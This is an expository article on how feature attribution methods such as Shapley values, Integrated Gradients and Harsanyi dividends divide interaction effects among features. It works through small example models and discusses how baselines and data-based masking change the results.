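# Comparing feature attribution methods on interaction effects when no true attribution is known

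## What attribution methods report and why no true answer is available

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of machine-learning models. For example, a neural network that screens loan applications takes in features such as income and age and outputs a score. An attribution method takes the network and one application and returns a number for each feature, meant to be that feature's share of the score. In an image model the features are usually pixels, and in a language model they are words or pieces of words. Engineers use the numbers to debug models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also considers a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

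Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often give different numbers for the same prediction. Nobody can look up the right numbers and discard the methods that get them wrong. For features that act jointly, this is true even when the model is a one-line formula.

### Baselines, masked inputs and completeness

For a model f with n input features and an input x = (x1, ..., xn), an attribution is a list of numbers (a1, ..., an), where ai is the contribution of feature i to the prediction f(x). Sundararajan and colleagues define it relative to a second input x′, the baseline, whose values represent the absence of each feature. They use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. A network needs a value for every feature, so even an absent feature must be given one. For images, a common choice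 is an all-black picture, and for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector.

A masked input switches off some features by setting them to their baseline values and keeps the rest at their actual values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, write x_S for the masked input that keeps the features in the set S. With three features and S = {1, 3}, x_S is (x1, x2′, x3). An input with n features has 2ⁿ masked versions, including the baseline and the full input. Some attribution methods use only the model's outputs on masked inputs. Others also use its gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly.

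Many methods impose a bookkeeping requirement called completeness: the attributions must add up to the prediction minus the output at the baseline,

a1 + a2 + ... + an = f(x) − f(x′).

Game theorists call the same requirement efficiency. It comes from the problem of splitting the bill for a shared service, where the parties' payments must add up to exactly the cost. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats the model as the cost function, the features as the parties, and the attributions as their payments. Completeness matters most where people use the model's score as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and less where they only want the top label. Some methods are not designed to satisfy it.

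### The joint term in a two-feature model

Attribution is easy when each feature contributes separately to a model's output. It is harder when part of the output arises only from features acting together, which is common in models. Two features interact when the influence of one on the output depends on the value of the other, roughly as *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines it. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises study rooms with the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if not. A book adds 3 by itself. The other 2 is added only when desk, lamp and book are all present, so masking any one of them removes it.

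A smaller model is enough to expose the difficulty:

g(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1²·x2, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0).

Across the four masked inputs, g is 0 at the baseline, 3 with only the first feature switched on, 0 with only the second, and 5 with both. A feature's single-feature effect is the part of the prediction it produces with everything else at baseline, so it is 3 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The remaining 2 of the 5 is an interaction effect, which appears only when both features are present.

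The term 3·x1 is fairly easy to attribute. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that a function of only one feature has a single possible attribution if the method must satisfy completeness and give zero to any feature that never affects the output. A third common requirement is linearity, which means that the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their attributions. Under all three requirements, the term 3·x1 has to go entirely to the first feature.

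The same requirements do not determine how to divide the term 2·x1²·x2 between its two features. Both features affect the term, so neither is required to get zero, and completeness fixes only the total. Any pair of shares that adds up to 2 therefore meets the requirements.

The 2 could be split equally, making the attributions 4 and 1, because setting either feature to its baseline value removes all of it. The first feature could instead get more because it enters squared, so doubling x1 quadruples the term, while doubling x2 only doubles it. If x1 is treated as already in place, x2 could get all of the 2, because switching on x2 then raises the output from 3 to 5. Each argument rests on a true statement about g, but no further property of g determines which statement should set the shares.

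Attribution methods disagree partly because they use different evidence. On the four masked inputs, x1² equals x1, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. A method that uses only the outputs for those inputs therefore cannot detect the exponent, and the two features appear symmetrical in the joint term. A method that uses gradients between the baseline and the input does detect the exponent. Whether the exponent should affect the attribution depends on what the user wants the attribution for.

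Some splits are arguably clearly wrong, even when no true attribution is known. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x1¹⁰⁰·x2 with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero, so the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added, gives each feature half. Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, accumulates gradients along the straight line from baseline to input and gives the first feature 100/101 of the total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split unsophisticated and "intuitively incorrect", and it is easy to sympathise with them.

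But the intuition does not generalize well. For example, the function min(x1, x2) returns the smaller of two numbers. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to x1, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. A small change in x2 leaves the output unchanged, which favours the first answer, but setting x2 to zero makes the output zero, which favours the second. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, yet they wrote that a preference either way "seems somewhat subjective".

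Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of (x1 + x2)³ at x1 = 5 and x2 = 1, where the output is 216. Integrated Gradients splits it into 180 and 36, in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value splits it into 170 and 46. The single-feature effects are 125 and 1, which leaves a joint effect of 90. The methods differ only in how they divide that 90. Integrated Gradients assigns 55 to x1 and 35 to x2, and the Shapley value assigns 45 to each. They disagree even though the formula is known and neither method makes an arithmetic error.

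Whichever split a method uses, its scores don't show whether the model contains an interaction. An attribution of 4 to the first feature of g could equally have come from the model 4·x1 + x2, which has no interaction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) criticizes per-feature scores in general for combining interactions with all other effects, so that a reader cannot tell whether a large score reflects the feature alone or its interactions with other features.

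### Two meanings of ground truth

A measuring instrument is usually checked against a known value. For an attribution method, that value would be a ground truth attribution, the attribution that would be correct for a given model and input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two senses in which researchers use "ground truth". It can refer to the data, meaning the features responsible for the label in the process that generated it, or to the model, meaning the features that move its output, whether or not the model's use of them is sensible.

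The features a model relies on can easily differ from those a person would expect it to use. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, and an evaluator scores each attribution by how much of its weight falls inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly. If the network relies partly on the leaf, an attribution that correctly shows this will score lower. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to box-based scoring, with a cabbage butterfly as their example.

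In tables of numbers, too, the data-generating process is an unreliable guide to the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that when the true data-generating function includes an interaction, a gap persists between the attributions for accurate models of different classes. Limited data and the randomness of training cannot explain this gap.

In the best case, the labels come from g itself and a network has learned g exactly, so the same formula describes both the data and the model. An observer with full access to both knows that both features matter and that their joint effect is 2, but still doesn't know how to divide that effect between them.

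Benchmark builders still need a number to score methods against, so they adopt a rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part of the input as the model's output on the full input minus its output with that part removed. They use synthetic data, where they can remove a part cleanly, without creating the half-erased inputs that removal produces in natural data. This improves the measurement of a removal's effect, but it doesn't settle how features should share a joint effect. The rule counts the full joint effect toward each feature, so that choice is made before any method is scored. On g, removing the first feature lowers the output by 5 and removing the second lowers it by 2, so the importances sum to 7 for an output of 5. These values correctly describe what happens when either feature is removed, but no method satisfying completeness can return them for g.

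Other benchmarks are more open about choosing what counts as a correct attribution. An overview of evaluation techniques from DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists synthetic tests whose reference explanations come from gradients or Shapley values. Ideally, such a dataset would admit only one valid rationale, but according to the overview this is not always the case. Agreement with a reference based on Shapley values is mostly evidence that a method resembles the Shapley value.

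Checking attributions against the model's behaviour is less circular, but the results can be hard to interpret. If an evaluator deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest and the model's score barely changes, the method may be at fault, the model may be behaving strangely, or the deletion may have produced an image unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished these explanations, so they turned to formal requirements.

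### One patient, four explanations

None of this would matter much in practice if the methods roughly agreed on real models. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show how badly they can disagree. They take a neural network that predicts diabetes from the Pima Indians dataset, a standard table of medical measurements, and pick one patient whom it classifies as diabetic. Then they explain that one prediction with four widely used methods. Two of them are Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The plain gradient method reports how steeply the output responds to each feature at the patient's own values. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on artificial points near the patient. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*,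 reprint the example, with these results:

| Method | Features the explanation singles out |
|---|---|
| Gradients | diabetes pedigree function (toward diabetic) as the most important |
| SHAP | glucose (toward diabetic) as the most important; body mass index (away from it) |
| LIME | glucose and body mass index (toward diabetic); insulin (away from it) |
| Integrated Gradients | glucose and body mass index (toward diabetic); blood pressure (away from it) |

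The pedigree function scores family history, so the first explanation points to the patient's relatives while the other three point to blood sugar. The disagreement over body mass index is worse, because two methods report that it pushed the network toward the diagnosis and SHAP reports that it pushed the other way. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations would have no hint that the others existed. As Rawal and colleagues say, no oracle is available in real situations, and the scoring test they propose, AXE, does not need one.

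The example is not unusual. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

We cannot tell how much of this disagreement comes from joint effects for the diabetes patient, because the four methods also differ in other ways, including what they compare the patient with and whether they run the network on artificial inputs. But the way a method divides joint effects could reverse a sign on its own. If body mass index alone raised a score by 1, and a joint effect with glucose lowered it by 4, a method that ignored the joint effect would report +1 for body mass index, while a method that split it equally would report −1.

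*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two methods mask features in the same way and differ only in whether they count interactions fully, partly or not at all, the difference between their scores for a feature consists entirely of interaction terms. The other source of disagreement it identifies is statistical dependence between features, which different ways of masking handle differently. When features have neither interactions nor dependence, the methods agree.

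The dispute is therefore largely about conventions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly finds that many leading methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and less because some explain better than others. Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed". That seems right for how a joint effect is shared among features, but some faults can be identified without knowing the true split. A method can still credit a feature that took no part in an effect, or leave part of the effect unattributed.

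A comparison can therefore start by splitting a prediction into single-feature and interaction effects and writing each method as a rule for dividing these effects among the features, as Deng and colleagues do. It can then sort the rules by stated criteria and test the methods on model outputs and on models with planted interactions, which provides evidence that the algebra cannot.

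## Splitting one prediction into single-feature and interaction effects

The effects of 3, 0 and 2 in the model g came directly from its formula. A trained network's formula has millions of weights, so nobody can find the interactions by reading it. But anyone who can run the network on masked inputs can use the outputs to split a prediction into these effects.

### Computing effects from masked inputs

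A feature's single-feature effect is the output with only that feature switched on, minus the baseline output f(x′). For a pair, switch on both features and subtract everything already explained, which means the baseline output and the two single-feature effects. After collecting terms, this leaves

H({1, 2}) = f(both on) − f(only 1 on) − f(only 2 on) + f(neither on).

Larger groups work the same way. The effect of three features is the output with all three on, minus the baseline output, the three single-feature effects and the three pair effects. For any group S, the result is

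H(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(x_T).

T runs over every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The output for T is added if T lacks an even number of the features in S and subtracted if it lacks an odd number. H(S) is called the Harsanyi dividend of S, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in a 1963 paper on bargaining. Mathematicians call the same formula the Möbius transform.

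For g the four outputs are 0, 3, 0 and 5, so the dividends are:

- 3 − 0 = 3 for the first feature,
- 0 − 0 = 0 for the second feature,
- 5 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 2 for the pair.

For the study-room network, whose score is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the calculation uses eight masked pictures. The score is 5 with all three objects present, 3 with the book and at most one other object, and 0 without the book. The dividend of the three objects together is 5 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 2, which matches the coefficient of desk·lamp·book.

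A dividend can also be negative. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a picture contains a desk, a lamp or both, and 0 otherwise. Each object has a single-feature effect of 1, and the pair has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The −1 corrects for counting the same evidence twice, so it shows that the desk and the lamp are redundant, not that they work against each other.

Real models can combine single-feature and interaction effects in one short sentence. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) examines a language model that scores the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. For "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the model outputs about 0.81, against about 0.54 at the baseline, so the effects must add up to roughly 0.28. The word "but" has a negative single-feature effect, but its attribution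 becomes positive once it includes a share of the interaction effects. The word pairs "bad, but" and "but, enjoyable" both get strongly positive scores. This makes sense because "but" after "bad" signals a reversal.

### Why the effects add up to the prediction

The dividends always add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, whatever the network. To see why, add H(S) over all groups, including the empty group, whose dividend is f(x′). The total is a long sum of outputs with plus and minus signs. Consider one of these outputs, f(x_T), from a masked input with m features still at baseline. It appears once with a plus sign in the dividend of T. It appears with a minus sign in the dividends of the m groups that add one more feature to T, with a plus sign in those that add two, and so on. Altogether its coefficient is

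1 − m + C(m, 2) − C(m, 3) + ... = (1 − 1)^m,

where C(m, 2) is the number of ways to choose two features out of m. For m of 1 or more, this is zero. The only output left is the one with no feature at baseline, f(x). In g, for example, the output of 3 with only the first feature on enters the first feature's dividend with a plus sign and the pair's with a minus sign, so it cancels. Removing the empty group's dividend from the total gives f(x) − f(x′).

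The same cancellation works for any masked input, so the output f(x_T) equals the baseline output plus the dividends of all nonempty groups inside T. These equations have only one solution, because an analyst can solve them one at a time, starting with single features, then pairs, then triples. Deng and colleagues require the effects to reproduce the network's output on every masked input, and they call this requirement faithfulness.

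The requirement is weaker than its name suggests, because any list of 2ⁿ numbers, even random ones, has dividends that reproduce it exactly. The dividends contain the same information as the masked outputs, arranged by group, so an exact match is no evidence that the network internally combines the features in those groups.

### Four axioms and a uniqueness theorem

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn ask whether a different split would be equally acceptable. They consider every method that gives a score to each group of features, and they impose four requirements, or axioms:

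- Completeness: the scores of all nonempty groups add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Null feature: if a feature never affects the output, every group that contains it scores zero.
- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if a group scores zero on some function, adding that function to the model leaves the group's score unchanged. This is a weaker version of ordinary linearity.
- Baseline test for interactions: if the output stays constant however the features in a group vary, as long as all other features are at baseline, that group scores zero.

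They prove that the dividend is the only method that satisfies all four. In the proof, let f_S be the model with every feature outside a group S frozen at its baseline value. The difference f − f_S is zero whenever the features outside S are at baseline, so by the baseline test S scores zero on it. By the linearity axiom, the score of S on f therefore equals its score on f_S.

The rest follows by working up from small groups. When every feature except feature 1 is frozen, every group containing another feature scores zero by the null feature axiom, so by completeness feature 1's score is the whole change in output. When only features 1 and 2 are unfrozen, their single-feature scores are already known, so by completeness the pair's score is the remaining change. In g, that is 5 − 3 − 0 = 2. The same method then gives the scores for triples, and so on up to the full set.

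Lundstrom and Razaviyayn let the input x vary, so that each group has a function, called its synergy function, instead of a single number. Their example is a + b·x1² + c·sin(x2) + d·x1·x2² with a baseline of zero. The empty group gets the constant a, the first feature gets b·x1², the second gets c·sin(x2), and the pair gets d·x1·x2². A group's Harsanyi dividend is the value of its synergy function at one input.

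The synergy functions also give "pure interaction" a precise meaning. A function is a pure interaction of the group S if it depends on every feature in S and no others, and is zero whenever any feature in S is at its baseline value. With baselines of zero, 2·x1²·x2 is a pure interaction of its two features, but x1·x2 + x1 is not, because x1 remains when x2 is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function, smooth or not, splits into pure interactions of distinct groups in exactly one way (with a constant counting as the pure interaction of the empty group).

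### What the baseline test rules out

Few people would object to completeness or the null feature axiom, but the baseline test is less obvious. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify it by saying that a feature at its baseline value is absent. If some features do nothing while all others are absent, they argue, those features do not interact on their own.

In the study-room network, the score is 0 without a book, whatever happens to the desk and the lamp, so under the axiom the desk and the lamp have no interaction effect as a pair. But they do interact in a picture that contains a book, where adding either one alone changes nothing and adding both raises the score by 2. The dividend assigns this 2 to the group of book, desk and lamp. Fumagalli and colleagues also describe a "full" interaction score, which measures a pair's interaction when all other features are present. This score is 2 for the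 desk and the lamp.

Dropping the baseline test would allow a quite different split. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which analyses language models with the same formula, uses two kinds of effect. An AND effect is a dividend, and it counts toward the output when all members of its group are present. An OR effect counts as soon as at least one member is present. To compute OR effects, an analyst starts from the full input and removes features, instead of starting from the baseline and adding them. For g, the two approaches give:

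| Group | AND effect (the dividend) | OR effect |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 3 | 5 |
| Second feature | 0 | 2 |
| Both features | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The OR effects of 5 and 2 are the losses from removing each feature. Both losses include the joint effect, so the pair's OR effect of −2 corrects for counting it twice. The OR effects also reproduce every masked output. With only one feature on, the output is that feature's effect plus the pair's, which is 5 − 2 = 3 for the first feature and 2 − 2 = 0 for the second.

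The OR effects satisfy completeness, the null feature axiom and full linearity. They fail only the baseline test axiom, because the second feature has an OR effect of 2 even though g is 0 for every value of x2 when x1 is at baseline. In the uniqueness theorem, then, only this axiom distinguishes adding features to the baseline from removing them from the input.

For g, adding seems the better choice, since the second feature does nothing by itself. For the network that detects a desk or a lamp, the OR effects are 0 for each object and 1 for the pair, which is arguably a clearer description than 1, 1 and −1. The baseline test is a sensible convention for methods that measure everything from a baseline, but nothing in the network requires it. It also assumes that the baseline represents absence. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no such baseline, and say that these methods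 may not suit those models.

### Sorting a Taylor series by feature

Deng and colleagues reach the same effects by another route, using derivatives. A Taylor series rewrites a smooth function as a sum of powers and products of powers, with coefficients that come from the function's derivatives at one point. They expand the network at the baseline. Each term has a degree vector κ = (κ1, ..., κn), which lists the power of each feature, and the term's value is

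I(κ) = D(κ) / (κ1! · ... · κn!) · (x1 − x1′)^κ1 · ... · (xn − xn′)^κn,

where D(κ) is the derivative of f at the baseline, taken κ1 times in the first feature, κ2 times in the second and so on.

Next, they sort the terms by the features they contain, ignoring the powers. Terms with only feature 1 go into one pile, terms with only features 1 and 2 go into another, and so on for every group of features. In a face-recognition network, a term with the square of an eye feature times a nose feature times a mouth feature goes into the pile for eye, nose and mouth. The sum of the terms in a pile is the effect of that group of features. For g, the series is the formula itself, so 3·x1 is one pile and 2·x1²·x2 is the other.

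They prove that the sum of each pile equals the Harsanyi dividend of its group. Masking a feature sets its factor (xi − xi′) to zero, which removes every term containing that feature and leaves the other terms unchanged. The output on a masked input x_T is therefore the baseline output plus the sums of the piles for all groups inside T. The dividends satisfy the same equation for every T, and these equations have only one solution, so each pile's sum equals its group's dividend.

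The theorem applies, for example, to e^(x1 + x2), whose Taylor series has infinitely many terms. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the dividend of the pair is e² − e − e + 1, or about 2.95. The pair's Taylor terms add up to 1 through degree two, 2 through degree three, about 2.58 through degree four and about 2.83 through degree five. The sum approaches the dividend as more terms are included.

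Fumagalli and colleagues prove the same result using functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into effects of groups of variables. They also define versions that average over data instead of fixing one baseline. The derivations from game theory, calculus and statistics all lead to the same numbers, but each starts by treating the baseline as absence, so their agreement is not independent support for that choice.

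### What the degrees add

The Taylor version also splits each joint effect into its component terms. For the function (x1 + x2)³ at x1 = 5 and x2 = 1, the joint effect of 90 is the sum of 3·x1²·x2 = 75 and 3·x1·x2² = 15, so most of it comes from the term in which x1 has the higher power.

The masked outputs do not contain this information, just as they do not contain the exponent in g. The function x1³ + x2³ + 18·x1·x2 has the same four masked outputs (0, 125, 1 and 216). Its joint effect is also 90, but it comes from a single term in which both features have power 1.

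*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) gets this extra detail without derivatives, by running the model at intermediate points between the baseline and the input and applying the dividend formula at each one. For g, moving the first feature a fraction t1 of the way and the second a fraction t2 produces a joint effect of 2·t1²·t2. The joint effect is 0.5 when the second feature is at its input value and the first is halfway there, but 1 when the positions are swapped, so the model's outputs alone are enough to detect the asymmetry that the exponent creates.

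Belahcen and Mussard find that using the extra detail changes the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases on German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants. This is perhaps less than one would expect. With ten steps per feature, using the extra detail also requires 121 model outputs for each pair of features instead of four. Some features, such as whether an applicant has a checking account, have no intermediate values, so for these Belahcen and Mussard mix the model's outputs at the two endpoints.

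### Where the Taylor version fails

The piles equal the dividends only if the Taylor series adds up to the network's output at the input. Fumagalli and colleagues make this a condition of their theorem. Deng and colleagues state their theorem for deep networks in general and deal with the main exception, the ReLU, in a footnote. The ReLU is a very common building block that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

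With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four masked inputs, so the pair's dividend is 1. But the function is flat around the baseline, so all its derivatives there are zero. Every term of the Taylor series is then zero, and the terms assigned to the pair sum to 0. The series doesn't capture the bend between the baseline and the input. If the baseline were on the bend, the derivatives wouldn't exist.

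Deng and colleagues suggest studying networks with softplus units, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, to gain insight into ReLU networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also point out that softplus can approximate the ReLU as closely as one wants. The softplus function is ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, and a larger β gives a closer approximation. But the function's Taylor series around a point a converges only within a distance of √(a² + π²/β²), which shrinks as β grows, so the approximation helps less than it seems to.

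In the example, no value of β gives both a close approximation and a series that converges at the input. The quantity inside the function moves from −1 to 1, a distance of 2, so the series converges at the input only if β is below about 1.8. At that setting the approximation is poor, with an output of about 0.39 at the bend, where the ReLU outputs 0. With β = 10 the error at the bend falls to 0.07, but the series converges only up to a distance of about 1.05.

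Networks that are smooth to begin with can fail too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list several common components, including sigmoid units and softmax layers, that make a network analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series around that point. They then assume that the series at the baseline converges everywhere in the input range, but in general it converges only near the baseline. For example, the Taylor series of the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), around zero diverges when z is more than π from zero, so it already fails for a single unit that receives a value of 4. *Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) shows numerically that the range of convergence shrinks toward zero as the sigmoid gets steeper.

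Experiments on small networks show the same problem. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression*, trained networks with one hidden layer of four or ten units and replaced each unit with the first few terms of its Taylor series around zero. The resulting polynomial made almost the same predictions as the network when the values entering the units stayed close to zero, but its predictions were wrong when many of those values did not.

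They repeated the test 500 times for each setting. Softplus units gave the smallest errors and tanh units, which are S-shaped like the sigmoid, gave the largest. Adding more terms lowered the average error slightly but made the errors much more variable, as you would expect if some of the series were diverging. *NN2Poly* (2021) extends the approach to deeper networks. It keeps the values in range by restricting the weights during training, so it doesn't help explain a network that has already been trained.

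The Harsanyi dividend avoids these problems because it depends only on outputs on masked inputs, which exist for any model. A method that divides each joint effect using only its total, as the Shapley value does, can therefore be written in terms of dividends even for a ReLU network. A rule that uses degrees has no such guarantee, and in many real cases it describes a smooth substitute for the network.

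### The cost of a complete split

Splitting a prediction completely into dividends requires the model's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with n features. The eight-word film review needs only 256 outputs. At a thousand inputs per second, twenty features would take about 17 minutes (about a million inputs), and thirty would take about 12 days (about a billion). A small 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features and about 10²³⁶ masked versions, which is too many to ever compute a complete split pixel by pixel.

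Computing an individual effect takes far fewer outputs. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the dividend of a group with s features needs only 2ˢ outputs, and that an analyst can reuse outputs from one group to the next. Computing all the single-feature and pair effects in the 784-pixel image takes 307,721 outputs, which is feasible. The part of the prediction that those effects leave unexplained is the combined contribution of all larger groups, but an analyst cannot tell from these outputs which groups are responsible for it.

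## How the baseline, the data and the grouping of features change the split

Harsanyi dividends are unique only after an analyst chooses which values stand in for absent features, whether those values depend on the data, and what counts as one feature. Each choice can change the dividends even when the model and the input stay the same.

### Moving the baseline

At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the model g(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1²·x2 has an effect of 3 for the first feature, 0 for the second and 2 for their interaction. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), the output is 0 at the baseline, 4 with only the first feature switched on, 0 with only the second, and 5 with both. The first feature's effect is now 4, the second's is still 0, and the interaction effect is 5 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 1. Half of the joint term has moved to the first feature's effect because the second feature is 0.5 even when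 it counts as absent.

With a baseline of (0, 1), the interaction disappears and the first feature gets all 5. With (0.5, 0), the second feature gets a single-feature effect of 0.5 that it did not have before. Fumagalli and colleagues give the interaction effect of a product term β·x1·x2 with a baseline of (b1, b2) as β·(x1 − b1)·(x2 − b2). This shrinks to zero as either baseline value approaches the feature's actual value. With an all-black baseline, for example, a pixel that is black in the picture cannot take part in any interaction, even if the network relies on its being black.

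The attributions also change. The Shapley value splits the interaction effect equally between the two features, so they get 4 and 1 with the first baseline and 4.5 and 0.5 with the second. A comparison of attribution methods therefore has to use the same baseline for all of them, because otherwise some of the difference between their results could come from the baselines.

### Filling in absent features from data

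Functional ANOVA avoids a single baseline by averaging. To find a group's effect, an analyst averages the model's output over the features outside the group, then subtracts the effects of all smaller groups. This is the dividend formula with average outputs in place of single ones. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three versions, which differ in how they fill in the absent features:

- The baseline version uses fixed values. Its effects are the ordinary dividends, and therefore also the Taylor effects wherever the series converges to the output.
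- The marginal version draws the absent values from the data, whatever the values of the present features.
- The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the present features.

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and a person is 190 cm tall. To treat weight as absent, the marginal version averages over the weights of all people, including those who weigh 45 kg. The conditional version averages only over the weights of people who are 190 cm tall.

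The versions can differ a lot. Suppose that in the data for g, both features are 0 in half of the cases and both are 1 in the other half:

| Absent features | First feature | Second feature | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Baseline (0, 0.5) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Marginal | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The last two totals are lower because they equal the prediction minus the average output, 2.5. The marginal version runs g on the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. The conditional version avoids that input, but it treats the two features as interchangeable because knowing either one reveals the other. Each feature alone raises the expected output from 2.5 to 5, and the −2.5 corrects for counting that rise twice.

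Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that the marginal and conditional versions are the same if the features are independent. If the model is linear, they show that the marginal version equals the baseline version with each feature's baseline value set to its average.

### An interaction in a linear model

The conditional version can report an interaction even when the model has none. Fumagalli and colleagues show this with the linear model β1·x1 + β2·x2 and two normally distributed features with means μ1 and μ2, variances V1 and V2, and covariance σ12. Its conditional interaction effect is

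−(x1 − μ1)·β2·σ12/V1 − (x2 − μ2)·β1·σ12/V2.

Suppose both coefficients and both variances are 1, both means are 0, and the correlation is 0.5. At the input (1, 1), the prediction is 2, and the average output is 0. Given only that the first feature is 1, the expected value of the second is 0.5, so the expected output is 1.5. The same holds for the second feature. The interaction effect is therefore 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1. The marginal version gives effects of 1, 1 and 0, as most people would expect from a formula that only adds two numbers.

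One simulation had four features and a fitted model, 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, that ignores the fourth. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional single-feature effects were about equally high for all four. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the formula for these effects gives about 6.5 for each feature in the model and 6.4 for the unused one.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, point out that averaging conditionally does not isolate pure interactions when features are dependent. They instead require each group's effect to be uncorrelated, over the data, with every function of any smaller set of that group's features. A linear model then has no interaction effects, because its separate terms already meet this requirement and the split is unique.

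This seems a better definition of an interaction, but Ferrere and colleagues assume that the data's density is bounded away from zero over the whole range of the features. Their theory therefore doesn't cover data in which some combinations of values are impossible, and those are the combinations people hope to avoid by conditioning. An analyst also has to estimate the data distribution to compute the effects.

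### Fidelity to the model or realistic inputs

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Marginal values gave no credit to body mass index, which the model did not receive, but conditional values did, because body mass index correlates with features in the model. Adding body mass index to the list of features to explain also lowered the other features' conditional values, although the model had not changed.

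*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that giving credit to a feature the model does not use can help to expose a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. But conditioning also requires a model of how the features relate to each other, and errors in that model affect the explanation.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. However, the test strongly favored that ranking, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in output from setting the feature to its average.

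For the second task, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to only one feature in a correlated group, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. When they switched to an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes, the model itself spread the credit. A biologist could therefore change the model instead of the attribution method.

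Critics of the marginal version object that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Sarpong and Commey describe two opposite recommendations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the marginal version for almost all uses, because conditioning treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the conditional version for risk management, because unrealistic inputs can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

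Researchers have not settled on a convention. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (February 2026) reports that the marginal version has become dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026) calls the conditional version standard. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for explaining decision trees, use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Ease of reading doesn't settle the choice either, because the variant that analysts rated clearest in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) draws every absent feature separately, which makes the inputs even less realistic.

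A fixed baseline requires less computation, since each masked input takes one run of the model instead of an average over many runs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) nevertheless calls the choice of a fixed baseline problematic and recommends the other two versions.

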